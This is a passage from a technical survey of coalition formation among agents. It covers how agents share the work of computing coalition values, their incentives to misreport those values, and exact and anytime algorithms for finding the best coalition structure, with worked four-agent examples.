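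The opposite pairs {1,3} and {2,4} and the grand coalition remain. Rotation would produce them more than once, because agents 1 and 3 would both arrive at {1,3}, and all four agents would arrive at the grand coalition. N-DCA therefore gives the opposite pairs to agents 1 and 2 and moves on to agent 3 for the grand coalition. The loads are 4, 4, 4 and 3, the same as under DCVC, but the coalitions are different:

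| Agent | Basic DCVC | N-DCA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {4}, {3,4}, {1,3}, {2,3,4} | {1}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,2,3} |
| 2 | {3}, {2,4}, {1,2}, {1,3,4} | {2}, {2,3}, {2,4}, {2,3,4} |
| 3 | {2}, {2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,2,3,4} | {3}, {3,4}, {1,3,4}, {1,2,3,4} |
| 4 | {1}, {1,4}, {1,2,3} | {4}, {1,4}, {1,2,4} |

(The version of DCVC with two blocks happens to leave only {2,4} with an outsider here. With six agents, though, it still asks agent 1 to value {4,5,6}.)

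For larger groups, the agents need a list of all the patterns that a coalition can form around the circle. Mathematicians call such a pattern a necklace. It is a ring of n beads, white for members and black for other agents, and two rings are the same necklace if one can be rotated into the other. Four agents have five necklaces with at least one white bead: a single agent, two neighbours, two opposites, a trio and the whole circle. Twenty-five agents have 1,342,183. A known algorithm generates the necklaces in an order that every agent can reproduce. For each necklace, an agent places itself at the first white bead and reads off its coalition.

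Two different necklaces never produce the same coalition, so a coalition is repeated only when its necklace looks the same after part of a turn. If a necklace's pattern repeats k times around the circle, it produces n/k different coalitions, and any n/k consecutive agents produce each of them once. N-DCA assigns the necklace to n/k consecutive agents, and starts assigning the next repeating necklace where the last assignment stopped. When n is a prime number, only the grand coalition repeats, so one agent computes one value more than the others.

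For other numbers of agents, N-DCA has two variants. One carries the starting point over from each repeating necklace to the next, as in the example. The other keeps a separate starting point for each coalition size, which in the example would give the grand coalition to agent 1 and make the loads 5, 4, 3 and 3. With 24 agents, separate starting points keep the agents' shares of each coalition size within one of each other, but their total loads differ by up to 14. Carrying the starting point over keeps the totals within one of each other, but the shares of a single size differ by up to 12. These differences are tiny compared with the about 699,050 values each agent has to compute.

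This seems to happen because Payne and Riley's program mixes the sizes as it generates the necklaces, though they treat it as a trade-off. If the agents went through one size at a time, as in the paper's six-agent example, carrying the point over would keep both differences to at most one.

### Five properties and a speed test

Payne and Riley judge the methods by five properties. Agents should divide the calculations without exchanging messages, compute nearly equal numbers of values, never repeat a calculation, bear a balanced computing load, and calculate values only for coalitions they belong to, which the paper calls self-interest.

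| Property | Negotiated shares | Lowest-numbered member | DCVC | N-DCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nearly equal numbers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No repetition | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced load | No | No | No | Yes |
| Members only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

DCVC's "no" for balanced load is rather harsh. The paper introduces this property to avoid giving one agent mostly small coalitions and another mostly large ones, and DCVC already divides the coalitions of each size almost equally. It fails only because agents need different numbers of operations to list their coalitions, a difference that Rahwan and Jennings had reduced to 17 milliseconds. The important difference between DCVC and N-DCA is whether agents must belong to the coalitions whose values they calculate.

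N-DCA takes longer than basic DCVC to produce its shares. Payne and Riley timed both on a laptop for 2 to 25 agents and found DCVC about 2 times faster for small groups and 5.8 times faster for the largest. With 25 agents, listing every agent's coalitions took 1.70 seconds under N-DCA and 0.29 under DCVC. N-DCA spends nearly 60% of its time rereading each necklace bead by bead, although successive necklaces often differ only near the end. Payne and Riley estimate that updating only the changed part could make DCVC only about 2.6 times faster. N-DCA uses about a third of DCVC's working memory, but both use little, at 348 and 1,064 bytes for 25 agents.

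The difference in speed between N-DCA and DCVC matters only if each value takes very little time to compute. With 25 agents, one agent lists its coalitions in 67 milliseconds under N-DCA and 12 milliseconds under DCVC, and must then compute about 1.34 million values. At one microsecond per value, the totals are about 1.41 and 1.35 seconds, a difference of 4%. At ten microseconds per value, the difference is 0.4%. It would be negligible for carriers that must solve a routing problem to compute each value.

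### Who can be trusted with a value

Rahwan and Jennings assumed that agents compute their whole share and report the results truthfully, and left enforcing this among selfish agents to future work. The assumption is reasonable for a fleet with one owner, but independent agents may have reasons to lie. In the four-agent game, agents 1 and 4 earn 80 together and 75 apart, so agent 1 would like to work with agent 4. Agent 3 would too, because agents 3 and 4 earn 80 together and 70 apart.

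Basic DCVC assigns the computation of v({3,4}) to agent 1. If agent 1 falsely reports 60, agents 3 and 4 appear to lose 10 by joining, and agent 4 is more likely to choose agent 1. Agent 1 loses nothing by lying, because it would never receive a share of what {3,4} earns. Even an honest agent has little reason to solve a hard routing problem for a coalition of other carriers, and it may need their private customer data to do so.

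N-DCA assigns the calculation of v({3,4}) to agent 3. Agent 3 risks losing a good partner if it reports too low a value, but it could still report one that is too high. If it claimed 100, agent 4 might join and only then discover that the two of them earn 80.

Riley, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *Distributing Coalition Value Calculations to Self-Interested Agents*, proposed a remedy for exaggeration in a forerunner of N-DCA. An agent that computes the value of a coalition also checks the value reported for the coalition of all the remaining agents. With the N-DCA shares above, agent 1 computes v({1,2}) and would also check v({3,4}). Agent 1 has reason to expose an exaggeration by agent 3 because it wants agent 4 as its own partner. Checking nearly doubles the work, from 15 calculations to 29 for four agents. No agent checks the grand coalition's value, because no agents remain outside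 it.

Riley and colleagues argued that members would not report too little, because they might then miss the coalition that is best for them. The argument is convincing for the coalition an agent most wants to join, but each agent belongs to many coalitions and can join only one. In the 2026 paper, Payne and Riley accept that a member may understate the value of one coalition to make another more likely. For example, agent 4 computes v({1,4}) under N-DCA, and could understate it as 70 if it would rather work with agent 3. Agent 2, which computes v({2,3}), would check the figure but may have nothing to gain by correcting it. Having members compute the values of their own coalitions removes the incentive to sabotage or neglect other agents' coalitions, but agents can still lie about their own. Payne and Riley leave open how to design rules under which every agent does best by reporting the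 truth.

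## Finding the best coalition structure exactly

Once the agents can look up any v(C), they need to find the coalition structure with the highest total value. Four agents can list all fifteen structures and add up the values in each. Thirty agents have far too many structures to list, so an exact method must rule out most of them without examining them individually.

### How hard the problem is

A small example with six agents illustrates the set-packing argument of Sandholm and colleagues. The coalitions {1,2,3}, {3,4}, {4,5}, {5,6} and {1,6} each have value 1, and every other coalition has value 0. The total value of a structure is then the number of these five coalitions it contains. The structure {1,2,3}, {4,5}, {6} has a total of 2. This is the highest possible total, because each of the five coalitions shares an agent with the next one in the list, and the last shares one with the first,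 so any three of them include two that share an agent.

A program that finds the best structure therefore also answers the set-packing question, and since set packing is NP-complete, structure generation is NP-hard.

The input in this example is short because it lists only five coalitions and leaves the other 58 at zero. With such lists, accepting a worse structure makes the problem only a little easier. If a list has z coalitions, the most valuable one is worth at least 1/z of the best total, because the best structure contains at most z of them. Sandholm and colleagues cite results showing that no polynomial-time method can guarantee much more, since even a guarantee of 1/z^(1−ε), for any fixed ε above zero, would imply fast randomized algorithms for all of NP.

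When any coalition may have any value, a method that is always right must in general read all of the roughly 2^n values, because a coalition it skips might be worth more than all the others together. This would be true even if P = NP. The practical question is how much more than 2^n work the method must do.

### Building up from small groups

The standard exact method comes from tax planning. Several American states, including Ohio, let a corporation group its subsidiaries when it filed its annual unemployment compensation payment, and the total bill depended on the grouping. Yun Yeh (1986), in *A dynamic programming approach to the complete set partitioning problem*, solved this kind of problem by first finding the best division of every small group, then using the stored answers for larger groups. Auction researchers later rediscovered the algorithm, known in the coalition literature as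 DP (dynamic programming).

Let f(C) be the highest total that the members of C can reach by dividing themselves into coalitions in any way. For a single agent, f(C) = v(C). For a larger coalition,

f(C) = max { v(C), max [f(C′) + f(C″)] },

where the inner maximum covers every way of splitting C into two non-empty parts C′ and C″.

This is correct because the best division of C is either C alone, with total v(C), or several coalitions. If there are several, we can split C into C′, which is one of them, and C″, which is the union of the others. Each part must be divided in the best way, because a better division of either part would raise the total for C. The best total is therefore f(C′) + f(C″). No other split can give more, since combining the best divisions of two parts always produces a valid division of C.

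DP goes through the coalitions in order of size, so the values of f that it needs are always ready. A coalition with s members has 2^(s−1) − 1 splits, and the option of staying together makes 2^(s−1) numbers to compare. Over all coalitions, the count is

Σ (number of coalitions of size s) × 2^(s−1) = (3^n − 1)/2.

The 3 appears because each agent can be in the first part, in the second part or outside C. The −1 removes the case where every agent is outside C, and the division by 2 is needed because swapping the two parts gives the same split. For four agents the count is 4 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 4 × 4 + 1 × 8 = 40.

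These are the results for the four-agent game:

| C | v(C) | Best split of C | Total of that split | f(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 30 | – | – | 30 |
| {2} | 40 | – | – | 40 |
| {3} | 25 | – | – | 25 |
| {4} | 45 | – | – | 45 |
| {1,2} | 50 | {1} and {2} | 70 | 70 |
| {1,3} | 60 | {1} and {3} | 55 | 60 |
| {1,4} | 80 | {1} and {4} | 75 | 80 |
| {2,3} | 55 | {2} and {3} | 65 | 65 |
| {2,4} | 70 | {2} and {4} | 85 | 85 |
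| {3,4} | 80 | {3} and {4} | 70 | 80 |
| {1,2,3} | 90 | {2} and {1,3} | 100 | 100 |
| {1,2,4} | 120 | {2} and {1,4} | 120 | 120 |
| {1,3,4} | 100 | {1} and {3,4} | 110 | 110 |
| {2,3,4} | 115 | {2} and {3,4} | 120 | 120 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 140 | {1,2} and {3,4} | 150 | 150 |

The highest total is 150. To find the structure that achieves it, DP starts from the grand coalition and follows the best splits. It divides the four agents into {1,2} and {3,4}, then divides {1,2} into {1} and {2}. It leaves {3,4} together because the pair earns 80, while its members would earn a total of 70 apart. The result is {1}, {2}, {3,4}. Splitting the grand coalition into {1} and {2,3,4}, or into {2} and {1,3,4}, also gives 150 and leads to the same structure. No other structure reaches 150.

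Together, the entries of f define a game in which merging two separate coalitions never loses value, because the merged group can always split up again. Game theorists call f the superadditive cover of v. For example, agents 1 and 2 earn 50 by acting together but could earn a total of 70 apart, so v({1,2}) = 50 and f({1,2}) = 70.

DP is much faster than listing every structure. At a billion comparisons a second, it would need 1.7 seconds for 20 agents, 7 minutes for 25 and 29 hours for 30. Listing the structures for 30 agents would take 27 million years. However, stopping DP early yields no structure, because it produces one only when it reaches the grand coalition, which comes last.

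### Skipping two thirds of the splits

Any one of the three routes to {1}, {2}, {3,4} would have been enough, which suggests that DP does more work than necessary. Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues (2015), in *A Hybrid Exact Algorithm for Complete Set Partitioning*, used this observation to develop optimal dynamic programming (ODP), an algorithm that keeps exactly one final step leading to each structure.

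ODP considers every split of the grand coalition. It splits a smaller coalition C into C′ and C″ only if each part has a member with a lower number than every agent outside C. For example, with four agents, it may split {1,2,4} into {1} and {2,4}, because 1 and 2 are both lower than 3, the only outsider, but not into {4} and {1,2}, because 4 is higher than 3. It therefore never splits a coalition that lacks agent 1 or agent 2.

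Every structure remains reachable under this rule. Suppose we list a structure's coalitions in order of their lowest-numbered members and merge the first two. The rule permits the split that undoes this merger, because every other coalition has a higher lowest number than either of these two. We can repeat this step until only the grand coalition is left. Reversing the mergers then gives a permitted route from the grand coalition to the structure.

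For four agents there are 25 splits altogether, and ODP considers 13:

- all seven splits of {1,2,3,4};
- all three splits of {1,2,3};
- two of the three splits of {1,2,4};
- the one split of {1,2}.

It finds 150 by splitting {1,2,3,4} into {1,2} and {3,4}. It no longer finds 150 through {1} and {2,3,4}, because it never splits {2,3,4} and so records that group's total as 115 instead of 120. The lower total does no harm if the agents want only the best structure. If they also want to know the most that every smaller group could earn by splitting up, which matters when sharing the payoff, they need the full table from DP.

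ODP considers as many splits as there are structures with two or three coalitions, which is (3^(n−1) − 1)/2. Each split of the grand coalition produces a different structure with two coalitions. Each permitted split of a smaller coalition C, together with the agents outside C as a third coalition, forms a structure with three coalitions, and each such structure arises exactly once. DP considers (3^n + 1)/2 − 2^n splits, about three times as many when n is large.

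A smaller set of splits would leave some structure unreachable, and the method would fail in any game where that structure was the best. Only one split leads to a given structure with two coalitions. The last step to a structure with three coalitions must split the union of two of them. There are three such splits, and none of them leads to any other structure with two or three coalitions. Each of these structures therefore needs a split of its own.

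This proof covers methods that choose in advance which splits to evaluate and then evaluate them one at a time. It does not rule out a method that evaluates many splits together, or one that uses the values to discard splits as it runs.

Michalak and colleagues timed both algorithms on a desktop computer. For 26 agents, DP took 6,127 seconds (1 hour 42 minutes) and ODP took 2,206 seconds (37 minutes), whatever the coalition values were. Each extra agent roughly triples the time, so ODP would need about 50 hours for 30 agents on that computer. Because ODP saves two thirds of the work, it can handle one more agent than DP in the same time. ODP has mainly been used in hybrid algorithms, which combine it with searches that discard unpromising structures.

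### Adding up all structures at once

Another approach finds the best total without comparing structures with one another. It computes a single very large number to which every structure contributes, and reads the best total from that number's length. In *Set partitioning via inclusion–exclusion* (2009), Björklund, Husfeldt and Koivisto developed this idea for a broad family of problems about dividing a set.

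The first step turns addition into multiplication. We choose a large base b and give each coalition C the weight b^v(C). The product of the weights in a structure is then b raised to the structure's total value. We add these products over all structures and write the sum in base b. If b exceeds the number of products, each possible total has its own digit, and the position of the first digit is the highest total.

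The second step adds over all structures without listing them. Suppose we pick k coalitions one after another and allow them to overlap. The products of their weights, added over all such picks, equal the k-th power of the sum of all the weights, which takes hardly any work to calculate. This includes many picks that aren't valid structures, and inclusion-exclusion removes them as follows:

1. For each set X of agents, do the calculation using only coalitions inside X, and count only picks whose sizes add up to n.
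2. Add the result if X leaves out an even number of agents, and subtract it if X leaves out an odd number.

A pick of coalitions that leaves out an agent is counted equally often with a plus sign and a minus sign, so it cancels. Every remaining pick includes all n agents, and since its coalition sizes add up to n, no agent appears twice.

As an example with two agents, let v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 2 and v({1,2}) = 2. In base 10, the weights are 10, 100 and 100. Two coalitions whose sizes add up to 2 must each contain a single agent. The set of both agents gives (10 + 100)² = 12,100, agent 1 alone gives 10² = 100, and agent 2 alone gives 100² = 10,000. Subtracting the last two from the first gives 12,100 − 100 − 10,000 = 2,000, or 2 × 10³. The coefficient is 2 because we could pick {1} and {2} in two orders, and the exponent 3 is their total value. The grand coalition contributes only 10², so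 the best total is 3.

There are 2^n sets X, and a standard shortcut computes the sums for all of them in 2^n steps times a polynomial factor. But if the values are whole numbers up to M, the digits needed for each number grow in proportion to M, and the running time is O*(2^n M). Rahwan and colleagues and Michalak and colleagues both give it as O(2^n), which omits the factor M because it counts each multiplication as one step, however many digits it involves. M can be large, and recording the same values in pence instead of pounds makes it a hundred times larger.

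Michalak and colleagues used the base n^n, which is 256 for four agents. In the four-agent game, the grand coalition's weight would be 256^140, a number with 338 digits. They tested the method only with values from 0 to 9, and it was still extremely slow. They estimated that it would need more than five months for 15 agents, while ODP takes 0.01 seconds.

The five-month estimate is extrapolated from runs with at most 11 agents, in which each extra agent made the program about six times slower. It may be too high, because with values limited to 0–9 the theoretical running time is 2^n times a polynomial, so the slowdown per agent must eventually fall towards a factor of two. This slower growth or a better program might reduce the time, but neither is likely to close a billionfold gap, and the method is of little use for dividing 15 or 20 real agents.

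### Rounding the values

The factor M is no longer a problem if a nearly optimal structure is good enough. Assume that no value is negative, let V be the largest value of any coalition, and let e be the fraction of the best total that the agents are willing to lose. We can then round every value down to a multiple of u = eV/n and find the best structure for the rounded values.

Rounding lowers each coalition's value by less than u. A structure has at most n coalitions, so its total falls by less than nu = eV. The best total is at least V, because the coalition worth V can form while everyone else stays alone. The best structure's rounded total is therefore more than 1 − e of its true total. The method returns a structure whose rounded total is at least as high, and rounding never raises a total, so the returned structure's true total is also at least 1 − e of the best.

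The rounded values are whole numbers no larger than n/e when measured in units of u. The running time is therefore O*(2^n/e), where the star hides the factor n, and no longer depends on the size of the original values.

In the four-agent game V is 140, so e = 0.2 gives u = 7. The value 115 becomes 16 units, 80 becomes 11, and 140 becomes 20. The structure {1}, {2}, {3,4} is worth 4 + 5 + 11 = 20 units, but three others tie with it: the grand coalition (true total 140), {1} with {2,3,4} (145), and {3} with {1,2,4} (145). In the worst case the agents would form the grand coalition and get 93% of the best total, above the guaranteed 80%.

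*Approximate Min-Sum Subset Convolution* (Stoian, 2024) uses similar rounding for a related problem, which takes a minimum instead of a maximum and needs a separate answer for every subset. Some of those answers may be tiny compared with the largest value, so the method has to repeat the rounding at many scales. Finding the best coalition structure needs only one scale, because only the total for all the agents has to be accurate.

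For 30 agents and a permitted loss of 1%, the rounded values go up to 3,000. Then 2^n/e is about 10^11, before counting the hidden factors and the time needed to multiply long numbers. ODP needs 3.4 × 10^13 simple additions to find the exact answer. It is not obvious from these figures which would finish first, but Michalak and colleagues' experience with long numbers favours ODP.

### Getting below 3^n

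For four decades after Yun Yeh's paper, nobody had an exact method for arbitrary values with a worst-case time below 3^n by more than a constant or polynomial factor. The same barrier stood in many other problems, because they share a basic operation called subset convolution. Given two functions f and g on sets of agents, their convolution h assigns to each set S the best total from dividing it in two:

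h(S) = max [f(A) + g(B)], over all A and B that have no agent in common and together make up S.

Either part may be empty. Direct calculation requires checking 3^n pairs because, as in DP, each agent is in A, in B or outside S.

Björklund, Husfeldt and colleagues (2007), in *Fourier Meets Möbius*, found a faster method for the version that adds up the products f(A) × g(B) instead of taking the maximum of sums. It takes about n² · 2^n additions and multiplications. To compute the maximum, they put the values in the exponent of a large base, which again brings in the factor M. Stoian conjectured in 2024 that no exact method for the maximum whose running time depends only mildly on the size of the values can reduce the 3 in 3^n to a smaller constant.

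Two years later, Stoian (2026) disproved the conjecture in *Truly Sub-3^n Min-Sum Subset Convolution and Join Ordering*, which gives a randomized algorithm that is always correct and takes O*(2.9987^n) steps on average, and a deterministic one that takes O*(2.9997^n). Both depend on a faster matrix product that Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) published in October in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Stoian developed the method with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within weeks of that publication.

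The matrix product here is the min-plus product, which adds pairs of entries and takes the smallest sum, whereas ordinary matrix multiplication multiplies pairs of entries and adds the results. The version below uses maxima, which is equivalent because reversing all the signs turns a minimum into a maximum. For D × D matrices, the textbook method takes D³ steps, and the new algorithm takes about D^2.998 steps on average.

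To express a convolution as matrix products, Stoian first divides the agents into three groups X, Y and Z and restricts where each may go:

- an agent in X must be in A or B;
- an agent in Y must be in B or outside S;
- an agent in Z must be in A or outside S.

Each row of the first matrix stands for a choice U of agents from Z to put in A. Each column of the second matrix stands for a choice W of agents from Y to put in B. The agents in X all belong to S, and the product tries every subset T of them as the part that joins A. The entry in row U and column W is therefore

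max [f(U ∪ T) + g((X \ T) ∪ W)], over all subsets T of X,

where X \ T means the agents in X that are not in T. This is the best total for S = X ∪ U ∪ W among the divisions that the restriction allows.

In the four-agent game, let both functions be v, and take X = {1,2}, Y = {4} and Z = {3}. Choose the row that puts agent 3 in A and the column that leaves agent 4 out, so that S = {1,2,3}. The four choices of T give these totals:

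| Agents of X that join A | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | {3} | {1,2} | 25 + 50 = 75 |
| 1 | {1,3} | {2} | 60 + 40 = 100 |
| 2 | {2,3} | {1} | 55 + 30 = 85 |
| 1 and 2 | {1,2,3} | None | 90 + 0 = 90 |

The largest is 100, which matches f({1,2,3}) in the table above.

Each choice of X, Y and Z permits each agent two of three places, so it covers 2^n of the 3^n pairs, and covering them all takes at least (3/2)^n choices. If the three groups are equally large, the matrices have D = 2^(n/3) rows and columns, and textbook matrix multiplication takes D³ = 2^n steps per choice. The total is then (3/2)^n × 2^n = 3^n steps, which is no improvement. But a multiplication method that takes D^2.998 steps saves a factor of 2^(0.002n/3) for each choice, which lowers the base from 3 to about 2.9986.

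Equal groups do not cover every pair. If every agent belongs to A, for instance, the restriction works only when Y is empty. Stoian therefore allows groups of all sizes, divides the agents into blocks of about √n, and builds an efficient set of choices for each block. Combining the blocks covers every pair but introduces an extra factor that grows more slowly than any exponential. The stated base of 2.9987 is just large enough to account for this factor.

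The paper applies the result to join ordering, which means choosing the order in which to combine a database's tables. It does not discuss coalition structures, but the result can be applied to them as follows. If v(∅) = 0, a group can stay whole by leaving one part empty, so convolving v with itself gives every group's best total from at most two coalitions. Convolving the result with itself gives the best total from at most four, because any four coalitions can be sorted into two pairs. Each round doubles the limit, so after ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds the limit is at least n and the result is f.

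Four agents need two rounds. The first round finds a best total of 145 for the grand coalition, from either {1} and {2,3,4} or {3} and {1,2,4}. It also raises the value of {1,2} to 70 by separating its members. The second round adds that 70 to the 80 of {3,4} and finds a total of 150. For 30 agents, five rounds are enough. The extra rounds multiply the running time by only a small factor, so finding the best coalition structure for whole-number values also takes O*(2.9987^n) steps on average. The values affect this time only through their number of digits, not their size.

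The improvement has no practical use at present. The ratio 3/2.9987 is about 1.00043, so even ignoring the hidden factors, the new method would do only 1.3% less work than 3^n for 30 agents. It would halve the work only at about 1,600 agents, where the list of values would have 2^1,600 entries, a number with 482 digits. Even this comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the hidden factors would multiply the work by far more than two at that size.

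The result is mainly of theoretical importance. It shows that an exact method can improve on 3^n by handling many splits together, although the base of 3 had seemed natural because each agent has three possible places. Since reading the values takes about 2^n steps, the best possible base for arbitrary values lies between 2 and 2.9987. A method near the lower end would be much faster for 30 agents, because 2^30 is about 190,000 times smaller than 3^30.

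## Searches that can be stopped early

On a desktop computer, ODP would need about 50 hours for 30 agents, and it produces no structure until it finishes. Carriers whose lorries leave at six in the morning need a structure by then. An anytime algorithm finds a valid structure quickly and improves it for as long as it runs, so the carriers can stop it when they have to.

Such an answer is more useful with a proof that its total is at least some fraction of the best possible. Without this guarantee, the carriers can't tell whether another hour of searching might double their savings or add nothing. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of agents who know that they have 95% of the optimum and decide that the rest of the search isn't worth the time. A guarantee also helps when self-interested agents have formed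 their own coalitions, because a system's designer can then judge how much value their choice has lost.

### What a partial search can guarantee

A partial search can guarantee a limit on how far its result falls short of the best structure, even if it never examines that structure. This is possible because structures share coalitions, so a search can cover every coalition without examining every structure. Sandholm and colleagues proved that it is enough to examine the grand coalition and every structure with exactly two coalitions. There are 2^n − 2 coalitions smaller than the grand coalition, and each two-coalition structure contains two of them, so the search covers 1 + (2^n − 2)/2 = 2^(n−1) structures.

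The proof assumes that no coalition has a negative value. Let B be the best total found. Every coalition appears in one of the examined structures, and any other coalition in that structure can't lower the total, so no coalition is worth more than B. The best structure has at most n coalitions, so it is worth at most nB, which means B is at least 1/n of the optimum.

The fraction can be as low as 1/n. If each of three or more agents earns 1 alone and every larger coalition earns 0, the search finds a total of 1, but the agents would earn n if they all worked separately.

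A search of fewer than 2^(n−1) coalition structures cannot guarantee how close its best result is to the optimum, because a coalition it misses might be worth a million times as much as all the others. Each structure contains exactly one coalition that includes agent 1, and there are 2^(n−1) such coalitions, so a search must examine at least 2^(n−1) structures to see every coalition.

No other set of 2^(n−1) structures works either. The same count applies to every agent, so a search of this size must include each coalition exactly once. One structure is the grand coalition. The other 2^(n−1) − 1 structures must contain the remaining 2^n − 2 coalitions, with at least two in each, so each has exactly two.

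In the four-agent game the search examines eight structures:

| Structure | Total |
|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4} | 140 |
| {1} and {2,3,4} | 145 |
| {2} and {1,3,4} | 140 |
| {3} and {1,2,4} | 145 |
| {4} and {1,2,3} | 135 |
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 130 |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | 130 |
| {1,4} and {2,3} | 135 |

The best total found is 145, which is 97% of the optimum of 150, but the search guarantees only 25% of the optimum. With 20 agents, it examines 524,288 coalition structures, about one hundred-millionth of all possible structures, and guarantees 5% of the optimum.

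Searching one more structure, in which every agent is alone, improves the guarantee from 1/n to 1/⌈n/2⌉, which is 1/2 for four agents. This structure is worth at most B, so the agents who are alone in the best structure have a combined value of at most B. Every other coalition has at least two members and is also worth at most B. If n is even, the best structure has at most n/2 of these larger coalitions, or n/2 − 1 if some agents are alone, so its total value is at most nB/2. If n is odd, it has at most (n − 1)/2 larger coalitions, and the agents who are alone add at most B, so the limit is (n + 1)B/2.

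Sandholm and colleagues then continue with the structures that have n − 1 coalitions, then n − 2, and so on. With 10 agents, the guarantee is 1/5 after 513 structures, 1/3 after 1,308 and 1/2 after 30,015, where it stays until the search has covered all 115,975.

Later methods improved the order in which structures are examined. Viet Dung Dang and Nicholas Jennings examined structures with at least one very large coalition first. Rahwan and colleagues describe a more general rule. If every structure can be cut into at most x groups of coalitions, and the coalitions in each group have appeared together in an examined structure, the best structure examined is guaranteed to be worth at least 1/x of the optimum. For nine agents, an algorithm that chooses structures by this rule guarantees half the optimum after examining about 2,000 structures. Sandholm and colleagues' order takes about 10,000,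 and Dang and Jennings's takes about 21,000, which is nearly all the possible structures.

These guarantees are low because they must hold for every possible set of values. For the same reason, they are useful when agents can observe only the total for a whole structure. A dispatcher who tries out different groupings of depots, for example, may see only the company's total bill. Agents that know the value of each coalition can do much better.

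### Bounds from the actual values

The IP algorithm, which Rahwan, Ramchurn and others first published in 2007, groups coalition structures into subspaces by the sizes of their coalitions. IP stands for integer partition, here a way of writing the number of agents as a sum of positive whole numbers. Four agents have five subspaces: {4}, {1,3}, {2,2}, {1,1,2} and {1,1,1,1}, where {1,1,2} contains all structures with one pair and two single agents. Thirty agents have 5,604 subspaces, few enough to consider one by one.

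IP first finds the highest and the average value of the coalitions of each size. In the four-agent game, these are 45 and 35 for single agents, 80 and 65.83 for pairs, 120 and 106.25 for trios, and 140 for the grand coalition. Adding them up gives two figures for each subspace:

| Subspace | Number of structures | Average total | Upper bound | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {4} | 1 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
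| {1,3} | 4 | 141.25 | 165 | 145 |
| {2,2} | 3 | 131.67 | 160 | 135 |
| {1,1,2} | 6 | 135.83 | 170 | 150 |
| {1,1,1,1} | 1 | 140 | 180 | 140 |

The upper bound for a subspace is the sum of the highest coalition values for the sizes in it. This bound is often too high because the coalitions it includes can share agents. For example, the bound of 180 for {1,1,1,1} counts agent 4 four times.

The average can be computed exactly without search because, within a subspace, every coalition of a given size appears in the same number of structures. The average total is therefore the sum of the average values for the coalition sizes in that subspace. For {1,3} this is 35 + 106.25 = 141.25. At least one structure in a subspace must reach the average, so the overall optimum is at least 141.25. The grand coalition earns only 140, so IP discards {4}.

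The search then goes as follows:

1. While reading the values, IP pairs each coalition with the coalition of all the other agents. This covers every structure with two coalitions and finds 145.
2. It discards every subspace whose upper bound is below the best total found so far.
3. It searches the remaining subspace with the highest upper bound, building structures one coalition at a time.
4. Before adding each coalition, it takes the total so far and adds the highest values for the sizes still to come. If the sum is below the best total found, it abandons that branch.
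5. It returns to step 2 until no subspace is left.

After step 1, the highest upper bound left is 180, so the agents know that 145 is at least about 81% of the optimum. IP searches {1,1,1,1} next and finds a value of 140. The highest upper bound is now 170, which raises the guarantee to 85%. Sandholm and colleagues' method guarantees only 50% after examining the same structures.

Only {1,1,2} remains. IP starts with {1} and {2}, where the bound is 30 + 40 + 80 = 150, and completing the structure with {3,4} gives exactly 150. With {1} and {3} the bound is 30 + 25 + 80 = 135, so IP abandons the branch without looking up {2,4}. It also abandons the branch with {2} and {3}, whose bound is 145. The other three branches are worth 130, 145 and 120, so 150 is the proven optimum.

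The savings are small with four agents but can be very large with 25. In tests on random values, Rahwan and colleagues found that the first answer was usually guaranteed to be worth at least 40% of the optimum, compared with 8% for earlier methods at 25 agents. With 27 agents, IP found the optimum in 0.175% of the time taken by IDP, then the fastest dynamic programming algorithm. On the hardest set of values, with 25 agents, IP had found a structure worth 90% of the optimum after about a tenth of its total running time.

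IP can be very slow in the worst case. Michalak and colleagues give a game in which the coalitions {1}, {1,2}, {1,2,3} and so on are each worth 1 and all others are worth 0. Every coalition worth 1 contains agent 1, so a structure can include only one of them and cannot total more than 1. But there is a coalition worth 1 of every size, so IP's upper bound for a subspace with k coalitions is k. IP therefore cannot rule anything out and constructs every structure, which for 30 agents takes far longer than a dynamic programme.

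### Combining the two approaches

IDP, the "improved" dynamic programme that Rahwan and Jennings published in 2008, selects the splits to evaluate using only the sizes of the coalitions. It evaluates every split of the grand coalition, but splits a smaller coalition only into parts that are no larger than the number of agents outside it. With four agents, IDP splits every pair, because each part has one member and there are two outsiders. It never splits a trio, because one part would have two members and there is only one outsider. It therefore evaluates six splits of pairs and seven of the grand coalition, for a total of 13, the same number as ODP.

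Every structure remains reachable. If the two smallest coalitions in a structure of three or more are merged, at least one coalition outside the merger is as large as either of them, so the rule permits the split that undoes it. Under the same rule, IDP never splits a coalition with more than two thirds of the agents, other than the grand coalition, because one part would contain at least half of the coalition's agents, which is more than the number of agents outside it.

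For large n, IDP does about as much work as ODP, but it is easier to combine with IP. ODP splits {1,2} and no other pair, so it searches scattered parts of the subspaces. IDP treats all coalitions of the same size alike and finishes searching whole subspaces, which IP can then skip.

The first combination, IDP-IP, ran IDP for coalitions up to a chosen size m and then switched to IP. *A Hybrid Algorithm for Coalition Structure Generation* (Rahwan, Michalak and Jennings, 2012) showed that a bad choice of m could make the search slower by orders of magnitude, and that the best choice depended on the coalition values. With 20 agents, running IDP up to size six took only 0.05 seconds, but on three of the six sets of test values it made the whole search much slower than IP alone.

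This happened because IDP-IP replaced each coalition's value with f, the most its members could earn by dividing themselves up. IP then had fewer subspaces to search, but their upper bounds were higher, so it could abandon fewer branches. In the four-agent game, the highest value of a pair is 80, but the highest f of a pair is 85 because agents 2 and 4 earn a total of 85 when apart. The upper bound for {2,2} therefore rises from 160 to 170.

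The 2012 paper's solution was to run both algorithms at the same time and keep the original values in IP's bounds. Michalak and colleagues developed this into ODP-IP, in which the size-based dynamic programme and IP help each other:

- IP abandons any branch whose coalitions could be rearranged for a higher total. Once the dynamic programme has found that agents 1 and 2 earn 70 apart, IP can ignore every structure containing {1,2}, which earns 50.
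- When the agents left over form a group that the dynamic programme has already solved, IP adds that group's f instead of trying all the ways to divide it.
- IP starts with the subspaces that the dynamic programme would reach last. If it finishes them early, the dynamic programme can stop early too.

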